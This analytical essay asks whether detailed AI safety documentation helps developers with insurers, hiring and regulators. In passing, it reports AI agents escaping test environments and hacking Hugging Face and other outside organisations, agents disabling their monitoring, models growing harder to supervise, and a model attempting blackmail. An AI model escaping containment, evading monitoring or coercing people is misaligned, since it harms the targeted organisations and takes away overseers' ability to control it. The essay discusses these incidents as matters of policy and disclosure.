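Cyber insurance has even discouraged documentation. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed insurers, lawyers and security firms for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a breach, insurers typically send the victim to a lawyer, who hires the investigators and often tells them not to write a full report because the victim's opponents might obtain it in a lawsuit. The victim and the insurer both lose information that could prevent another breach. Lawyers could also discourage AI developers from writing full incident reports.

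AI may be harder to price than hacking because, as Eling notes, an AI system can cause losses without being attacked, through a wrong prediction or a gradual decline in quality. The available figures also measure different things. In the four databases Eling used, reported incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, and he warns against treating those rates as estimates of insured losses. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI lawsuits increased by 978% from 2021 to 2025, or about 81% a year.

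Eling finds transparency problems in 82.1% of the AI incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This doesn't show that opaque systems are riskier, because the database leaves out opaque systems that caused no harm. If 82% of all AI systems were opaque, opaque systems would be no more likely than transparent ones to cause incidents. To set a discount, an underwriter would need to compare claims for transparent and opaque systems.

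### Insurance as a form of regulation

Some researchers hope insurers will in effect regulate AI developers by inspecting them and charging more for dangerous behaviour. Trout develops this argument most fully. He works at AIUC, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market, though other organisations funded the research.

Trout starts from an ideal world in which companies pay for all the harm they cause and so take the right amount of care. Real companies may take too little care because they have too little money to pay their victims, are racing a competitor, or have overconfident founders. Insurance adds the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can counter it with deductibles, inspections, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, and refusal to cover reckless customers. If these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard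 causes, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

He expects this effect to be small for everyday product failures, because customers already punish them. Insurers could do more good on large accidents that harm outsiders, which Tsoy's model leaves out.

Insurers now cover very little of the catastrophic risk from AI. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single error. He estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay that much themselves, so he doesn't think insurance would change their behaviour by covering damages they couldn't otherwise pay. It could still make them attend to risks that competition leads them to neglect.

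Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a single company sets up to cover itself, because they have little reason to be strict with their owners.

Critics doubt that insurers would do this well. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose examples include insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff have since applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI.

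Insurers have few losses to learn from. Suppose that firms using poorly documented models have a 2% chance of a claim each year and firms using well-documented ones have a 1% chance. An insurer would need a year of data on about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this twofold difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. By the time it had collected the data, the developers would have replaced the models, perhaps more than once.

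AI losses can also happen all at once, because many companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, its payments will rarely exceed $20 million. If all 1,000 firms use one model and a single flaw causes all the failures, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve. A discount for the best-documented model would increase this risk by attracting more customers to it, so a prudent insurer might charge those customers extra for relying on the same model.

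The third problem is pricing a very rare, very large disaster. For a $20 billion loss, a chance of one in 1,000 a year implies a premium of at least $20 million, and a chance of one in 100 implies at least $200 million. Anthropic's risk report rates catastrophic misalignment risk as "low", which could mean either. Trout points to nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics as cases where insurers have had to price catastrophes with little evidence, so a lack of data doesn't rule out a market. But insurers then have to rely heavily on judgement, and a developer that explained its reasoning in detail might sway that judgement in either direction.

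Policymakers disagree about what they want from insurers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to strengthen the insurance market so that it speeds up the use of AI. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared research.

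A mutual might be the first insurer with both the expertise to judge detailed safety documentation and a strong reason to do so, because its members would share the cost of each other's disasters. It would probably want more than a public system card contains, including the passages developers redact. Members could then get lower premiums by showing the mutual their files, without publishing anything more.

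## Does openness about safety help a laboratory hire and keep staff?

No public figures show that detailed safety documentation helps an AI laboratory hire or keep staff. Anthropic publishes long system cards and loses fewer people than its main rivals, but its shares, culture and success would explain that at least as well. In field experiments, workers have accepted lower pay from employers that seemed socially responsible, but those employers gave that impression with a few sentences rather than a technical report.

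Detailed safety documentation ought to be good at earning researchers' trust. A candidate for a safety job can usually tell a thorough system card from a thin one, which few purchasing managers can do. Current staff already know much of what a system card contains, so they mainly learn from it how much their employer is willing to admit in public.

If openness about safety helps a laboratory hire and keep staff, safety-minded researchers should be more likely to accept offers from a laboratory that publishes its safety work in full than from a similar but more secretive one. They should also accept lower pay there and stay longer. Most of the public data cover how long people stay and where they go next.

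### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many new hires were still at each company two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's group was hired between 2021 and early 2023.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data on arrivals and departures. Zeki, a British company, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Its results rest on public information from August 2026 and may miss some people. The table shows hires per leaver for 2025, except for DeepMind, whose figure is for the third quarter of 2026.

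| Company | New hires still there after two years | Hires per leaver | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of DeepMind's leavers it hired in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not reported | 21% |

Anthropic leads every column, but its 80% retention rate is weak evidence about the effect of documentation. The people it hired between 2021 and early 2023 joined before it adopted its safety framework in September 2023, so the framework can't have attracted them. It could have helped to keep them, but DeepMind's retention rate was almost as high. If each group had 200 people, the margin of error on each rate would be between five and six points, much more than the gap between the two companies. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is more likely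 to be real, but OpenAI was also publishing system cards, so documentation may not explain it.

Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) says Anthropic and OpenAI are too small and too young for a reliable comparison. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) names Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that set the standard for keeping engineers. Netflix has no frontier model to document. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no newer retention figures for individual laboratories.

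The number of hires per leaver depends heavily on growth. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. One doubles in size, so it has to hire 1,100 people and scores 11. The other grows by a tenth, hires 200 and scores 2, although its staff are just as loyal. A simple formula removes the effect of growth:

leavers as a share of starting staff = g / (r − 1)

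Here g is the yearly growth rate and r is the number of hires per leaver. Anthropic's share is 1.52 / 21, or about 7%, and OpenAI's is 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates may cover a longer period than the ratios. But Anthropic seems to lose people more slowly, and not just because it is growing faster.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It expected some of this, since Anthropic was the exciting new startup and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team. Fortune (2025) adds that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict non-compete agreements to keep researchers, so a high retention rate can mean that people find it hard to leave.

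Offer acceptance rates would test recruitment more directly. SignalFire puts Anthropic's rate at 95%, so better documentation could raise it by at most five points. Estimating how much documentation contributes to that rate would require comparable figures for rivals, or for Anthropic when its documents were shorter.

### Pay, shares and freedom to publish

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and low morale. None of these reasons involves safety documentation. Meta hired almost as many of the departing employees as Anthropic did.

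Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's highest offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. According to the technology site OODAloop, he added that employees were staying anyway. They may not have been accepting lower pay, however, because Anthropic's shares could rise in value. For example, an engineer might choose between $3 million a year in cash from Meta and $500,000 in salary plus $500,000 in shares from Anthropic. If the engineer expects the shares to grow sixfold, Anthropic's package is worth $3.5 million, so staying pays better whether or not the engineer has read any of Anthropic's safety documentation.

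SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success partly to its culture, citing its openness to unconventional thinkers, the autonomy it gives staff, flexible working and a lack of office politics over titles. It also suggests that engineers like to work on products they use, and that many developers prefer Claude. These explanations may be right, but SignalFire didn't test them against one another.

Others move for a particular project or for personal reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the startup she co-founded, because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

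The effect of a company's safety documents on hiring is hard to separate from the effect of its mission. Someone who joins Anthropic because it takes AI risk seriously may see its long system cards as proof that it does. But the same person might have joined without them, because of the founders' reputations, the company's research or a conversation with a friend who works there.

The closest thing to evidence about openness itself comes from DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI. Staff found it harder to publish work that might help competitors or expose weaknesses in Google's products. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

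The timing only partly fits. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The new rules arrived roughly halfway between those dates, so these two figures aren't enough to tell whether the fall began before the rules did. Google was also reorganising the laboratory around Gemini. One former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

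Older studies reviewed in Burbano (2016), *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, suggest that scientists will give up some pay to be allowed to publish, and that better qualified scientists will give up more. But a published paper builds its author's reputation, whereas a system card usually appears under the company's name. A laboratory could therefore attract these scientists by letting them publish their research, even if it kept its system cards short.

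### What staff have said in public

Staff who resign or sign letters often give their reasons. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a move that fits the trust argument. However, he complained about OpenAI's priorities and his team's shortage of computing power, not about what the company published.

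Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave a reason more closely related to openness when he left that October. He said OpenAI reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He also wanted more independence, so he left the industry instead of moving to a more open laboratory.

Also in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reports that they objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism". They wanted individual employees to be able to speak openly, which a developer could allow or forbid however detailed its system cards were.

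The largest such letter, Pacing the Frontier, appeared in July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list taken on July 28 has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Soon afterwards, the programmer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324.

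Anthropic employees account for 47% of the 1,134 names on the July list of the open letter's signatories, although the company employs far fewer people than Google. An openly safety-minded company may attract staff who worry about AI. But Amodei also signed the letter, so his employees ran little risk by signing. The letter wasn't a protest against employers in general either, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

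Most of the signatories' comments are about the pace of progress and the need for coordination. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to asking for documentation when he called for more transparency about how laboratories train their most advanced models and use them internally, so that the public and policymakers could make informed decisions. He didn't say that such transparency affected where he wanted to work.

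One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He is a rare example of someone giving up money over safety, and the laboratory he left is one of those that document their risks most fully.

Staff at rival laboratories have also supported a competitor in court. They were among the 38 AI company employees who signed a brief in Anthropic's case against the Department of War, warning that the government was chilling debate. The signatories were defending the freedom to discuss risks, which laboratories need in order to publish candid system cards. This is some evidence that researchers value candour, but signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than changing jobs or taking a pay cut.

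### Experiments on pay and social commitments

Economists have measured how much pay people will give up to work for a company that does some good. Burbano ran two experiments in online labour markets with workers who did not know they were in a study.

In the first experiment, Burbano recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small jobs, and analyzed 434 of them. She randomly assigned them to see either no extra message or one of four messages about the employer's gifts to charity. The workers then stated which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task of interpreting an image. The system picked a payment at random and offered the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount. Overstating the minimum they would accept could only lose them the task, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

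Workers who saw no message asked for 15.8 cents on average, and those who saw one asked for 14.0 cents. The difference, about 12%, was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The best workers, those with perfect approval ratings, responded much more. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, but the message reduced that premium by 6 cents.

For the other experiment, Burbano worked with a real startup that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants saw a message saying that the company wanted to have a positive effect on society and the environment. Those who saw it bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the others' $130.59. A few very high bids inflated the gap, which shrank to $33 when Burbano left out the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants. The message also promised excellent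 service to customers, so part of the effect may have had nothing to do with social responsibility.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, looked at applications instead of wage demands. They set up a data-entry company and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and each was sent one of four e-mails at random. The e-mails offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and half included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities, which the company charged only at cost.

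The extra $4 an hour raised applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised them by 24%. If the effect of pay is roughly proportional, the sentences raised applications as much as an extra $3 an hour would have. Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants for ten days to record details of street photographs. They estimated that each unit of work cost about 25% less from people who had received the sentences. But they also cite a study by List and Momeni in which an employer's social commitments led some workers to misbehave more.

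### Four sentences or 200 pages

Experiments like these are evidence that people will give something up to work for an employer they respect, but much weaker evidence that detailed safety documentation helps a laboratory hire or keep staff.

The workers saw either a message or no message, but Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to be developing AI for the good of humanity and both publish system cards, so only Anthropic's extra detail could win it a candidate. Burbano tested something slightly similar in a side experiment by giving some workers general facts about the company, in a text about as long as the charity message. They thought no better of the employer than workers who had read nothing, so length alone made no difference.

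The messages may have worked because workers took them as a sign that the employer treated its staff well. In Burbano's survey, workers who saw the charity programme this way asked for nearly 4 cents less than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense for people who know nothing else about an employer. AI researchers with an offer from a laboratory have met the team and often know people who work there, so they need such a sign less.

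A detailed report has one advantage over a mission statement, since admitted failures are easier to believe than promises. A safety researcher who can check the methods might trust the company's mission more. Nobody has measured how many candidates reason this way, and it would take a large laboratory to do so. If 85% of candidates accept their offers and a guide to the company's safety reports would raise that to 90%, recruiters would need to make about 1,400 offers, with the guide included in a random half, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

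### Candour that puts people off

Candid reports could also discourage some people from applying to a laboratory. An engineer who reads that a model attempted blackmail, or that the company has raised its estimate of catastrophic risk, may decide not to help build the next model. The same reports may attract safety researchers who see important work to do. If both effects are strong, documentation would change who applies without necessarily changing how many.

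There is no sign so far that openness about safety has caused a large loss of staff. Anthropic published the blackmail finding in May 2025, and over the whole year it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. The company's rapid growth could be obscuring a smaller effect.

The work of writing the reports may matter more to existing staff. In his comment on the July letter, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. System cards come out on the same schedule as the models, so researchers often write them when they are already short of time. If a card takes 20 researchers two weeks and the laboratory releases six models a year, the cards take 240 person-weeks, or about five people working full time. A safety team of 100 would spend 5% of its time on system cards, and a team of 20 would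 spend a quarter. People who joined to do research might accept the smaller share, but the larger one could be a reason to leave.

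## Do regulators treat thorough documenters more leniently?

Regulators have so far given AI developers little visible credit for detailed safety documentation. EU law lets officials consider a developer's voluntary commitments when they set a fine, but no fine has yet tested this. American state laws mostly punish developers for making false statements or failing to do what they said they would. The best evidence that admitting mistakes earns leniency comes from environmental regulation and medicine.

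Goodwill from regulators can mean three things:

- a legal benefit, which a law or official guidance gives to anyone who meets its conditions
- discretion, where officials check a company they trust less often or punish it less
- influence, where lawmakers listen to a company when they write the next rule

A developer can plan around a legal benefit because it is written down. Regulatory discretion is harder to detect, since officials rarely explain why they left a company alone. Influence could be worth more than either, but it is hard to tell how much comes from documents rather than lobbyists.

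### What signing the EU's code brings

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which they finished in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps manage the risks.

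Signing the Code is voluntary and brings two legal benefits. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers must prove that their own methods are adequate. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't specify how much the commitments reduce a fine. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If signing reduced the fine by a fifth, it would save €60 million, but only if the Commission would otherwise have imposed the maximum. With a 5% chance of that in a given year, the expected saving would be €3 million.

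The Commission also suggested that it might use its discretion in favour of signatories. In its 2025 guidelines, it told developers who did not sign the code of practice to expect more requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised signatories a "clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

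Developers get these benefits by signing the Code, and writing a fuller report than it requires does not entitle them to more. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, one of the least transparent large developers, signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the remaining obligations. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews (2025)).

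### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes its approach until then as "very cooperative". His firm represents AI developers before EU regulators, so he saw this at first hand.

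The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

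The letters about training data are the clearest sign so far that documentation and cooperation can save a developer trouble. But the training-data summary is a pass-or-fail requirement, so a minimal one that met it would presumably have kept these companies off the list. The Commission has not said which developers received the safety questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it was harder on Meta than on the signatories.

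The AI Office has since focused on two companies that did sign. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies published accounts of the incidents. The AI Office judged those accounts insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

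On November 6 the office sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which affected Europe, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

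Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Signing the Code and publishing a report did not spare either company the hardest questions of the AI Office's first four months. The incidents were serious enough that any regulator would have asked about them, and ECO reports that Virkkunen knew of cases at other companies too. The AI Office could still be lenient later, by setting a smaller fine or accepting promises of improvement instead. There may also be no penalty. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

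Some campaigners want the Commission to rely less on what developers write about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as test results. These checks would help developers whose documents are accurate.

### State laws in California and New York

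California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires a short report with each new model, which can be a system card, and bans misleading statements about a developer's compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

The law sets no minimum level of ambition for the framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in an interview for *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A developer breaks the law if it delivers only nine of ten promised safeguards, but not if it promises three and delivers them all. The nearest thing to protection is an exception for false statements made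 in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar incentives. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue those that fail to file a report or that make false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026, came closest to rewarding safety work with legal protection. The law deals with independent auditors, so any benefit would come from something like a certificate and not from a developer's own documents. Pillsbury, a law firm, told clients in April 2025 that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". The bill's successive versions, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), became less generous to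 developers:

1. An early draft gave a certified developer an affirmative defence. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the developer could defeat the claim by showing the certificate.
2. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could try to prove otherwise.
3. In the final text, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. A jury can consider it along with everything else.

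The enacted law contains no legal defence. It does not require developers to hire auditors, and the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

| Rule | What a developer can gain | What it can be punished for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An accepted way to show compliance, and commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | Breaking the AI Act, or giving officials wrong or misleading information |
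| SB 53 (California) | Compliance, and an exception for honest mistakes | Missing documents, breaking its own framework, misleading statements |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Compliance | Missing reports, false statements |
| SB 813 (California) | An audit that a court may take into account | Nothing new |

### OpenAI's own rules as evidence against it

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation rests on two of OpenAI's documents. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research if the model poses a "High" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project found no sign of the safeguards against deception and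 sabotage.

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework was perfectly clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

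The Midas Project made another accusation in September, this time about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had published this separate document in May to meet its legal duties, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how that approach fits particular regulations.

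At $1 million per violation, three releases could cost OpenAI up to $3 million. If a court counted every missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million, still a small sum for the company. The bad publicity from the accusation does more damage, because loss of control is what went wrong in July.

Critics can also use a framework's definitions against the company that wrote them. After the attack on Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability. If it did, OpenAI would have had to add stronger safeguards before developing the model further. Nobody could have made this argument if the framework had offered only general assurances.

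These accusations all depend on promises OpenAI made, not on it having disclosed too much about its models. OpenAI could have avoided them by making fewer promises or keeping better records. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that such commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a launch. If so, a cautious lawyer has good reason under SB 53 to cut the commitments.

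### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under public nuisance law and unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, rather than under SB 53. He is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

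Two parts of the case concern what OpenAI has published. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the company "assured the public" that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and research it published about a month later showing that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

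OpenAI's disclosures after the attack earned it no credit in the complaint. Its spokesperson cited a detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to the affected organisations. But Bonta blamed a "lack of transparency" for nobody knowing the full extent of the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relays reporting by the trade publication CyberScoop, he complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

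Anthropic offers a partial comparison. In September, Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but in November he sued only OpenAI. The incidents themselves are a simpler explanation than Anthropic's longer documents and habit of publishing bad news, which someone who believes in the trust argument could credit. The Vanguard USA reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days. OpenAI argues that he has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Bonta could still sue Anthropic.

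### The federal government and future rules

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry. An official there confirmed to Reuters in September that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The agency hasn't accused any of them of breaking the law, and it evidently did not exempt those that publish the most safety documentation.

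The Federal Trade Commission's record on privacy suggests how it might use safety documents. Federal law bans deceptive business practices but has never required most companies to publish a privacy policy, so the agency built many of its cases on promises that companies had chosen to make. In 2014, for example, it charged Snapchat with deceiving users by saying their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that claimed to monitor all its test agents and didn't.

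The White House takes a milder approach. On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles". The accord contains no enforceable duties, so it creates no penalties that regulators could reduce for thorough documenters. The Federal Trade Commission might still question a company that signed the accord and then ignored it, if the agency treated the signature as a promise to customers.

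Size and political importance explain the guest list for that meeting better than system cards do. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both attended, although Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code and xAI has a poor record on transparency. Anthropic attended a few days after a court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude it.

Documentation may have had more influence on state law. Before SB 53 passed, several laboratories were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks and system cards, and the law made both compulsory for large developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, noting that it already did most of what the bill required. Complying with such a law costs less for companies that already follow these practices than for their less careful rivals. This advantage is the most plausible regulatory reward that early documenters have received, although Anthropic and OpenAI both benefited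 from it.

A company can also get its views heard without having supported the rules. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI under the existing rules less than three months later.

### Polluters that reported themselves

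The best evidence that regulators are more lenient with companies that report their own violations comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If a factory saved $20,000 by not replacing a filter and faced a further $100,000 as punishment, reporting the violation under the policy would cut the total from $120,000 to $20,000.

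Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared facilities that had reported their own violations with similar ones that hadn't, and found that regulators shifted inspections away from the self-reporting facilities. This trust was justified, because those facilities went on to comply better and had a better environmental record.

That is a measured benefit of regulators' discretion, in addition to the smaller fine the law provides. An earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported.

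AI developers can't yet count on either condition. The AI Office has been able to enforce its rules only since August, and neither California nor the EU promises a set reduction in penalties for a developer that reports its own breach. The Audit Policy also covers specific violations that a company reports to the agency, and inspectors can visit the site to check whether it has fixed them. A system card instead publicly describes a model's weaknesses, most of which don't break any law.

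The policy doesn't apply to repeated violations or to those that cause serious harm, so OpenAI might have got no relief for the attack on Hugging Face under an equivalent AI policy. The developers most likely to benefit would be those that reported a small lapse early, such as a missing evaluation or a late incident report.

### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Hospitals long feared that admitting errors would invite lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients when their care had gone wrong. It apologised and offered compensation when it found that it was at fault, and defended itself when it thought the care had been reasonable.

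Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared the period before the programme with the period after the hospital had fully introduced it. Monthly new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and monthly lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospital also resolved claims faster and spent less on compensation and lawyers. However, claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement.

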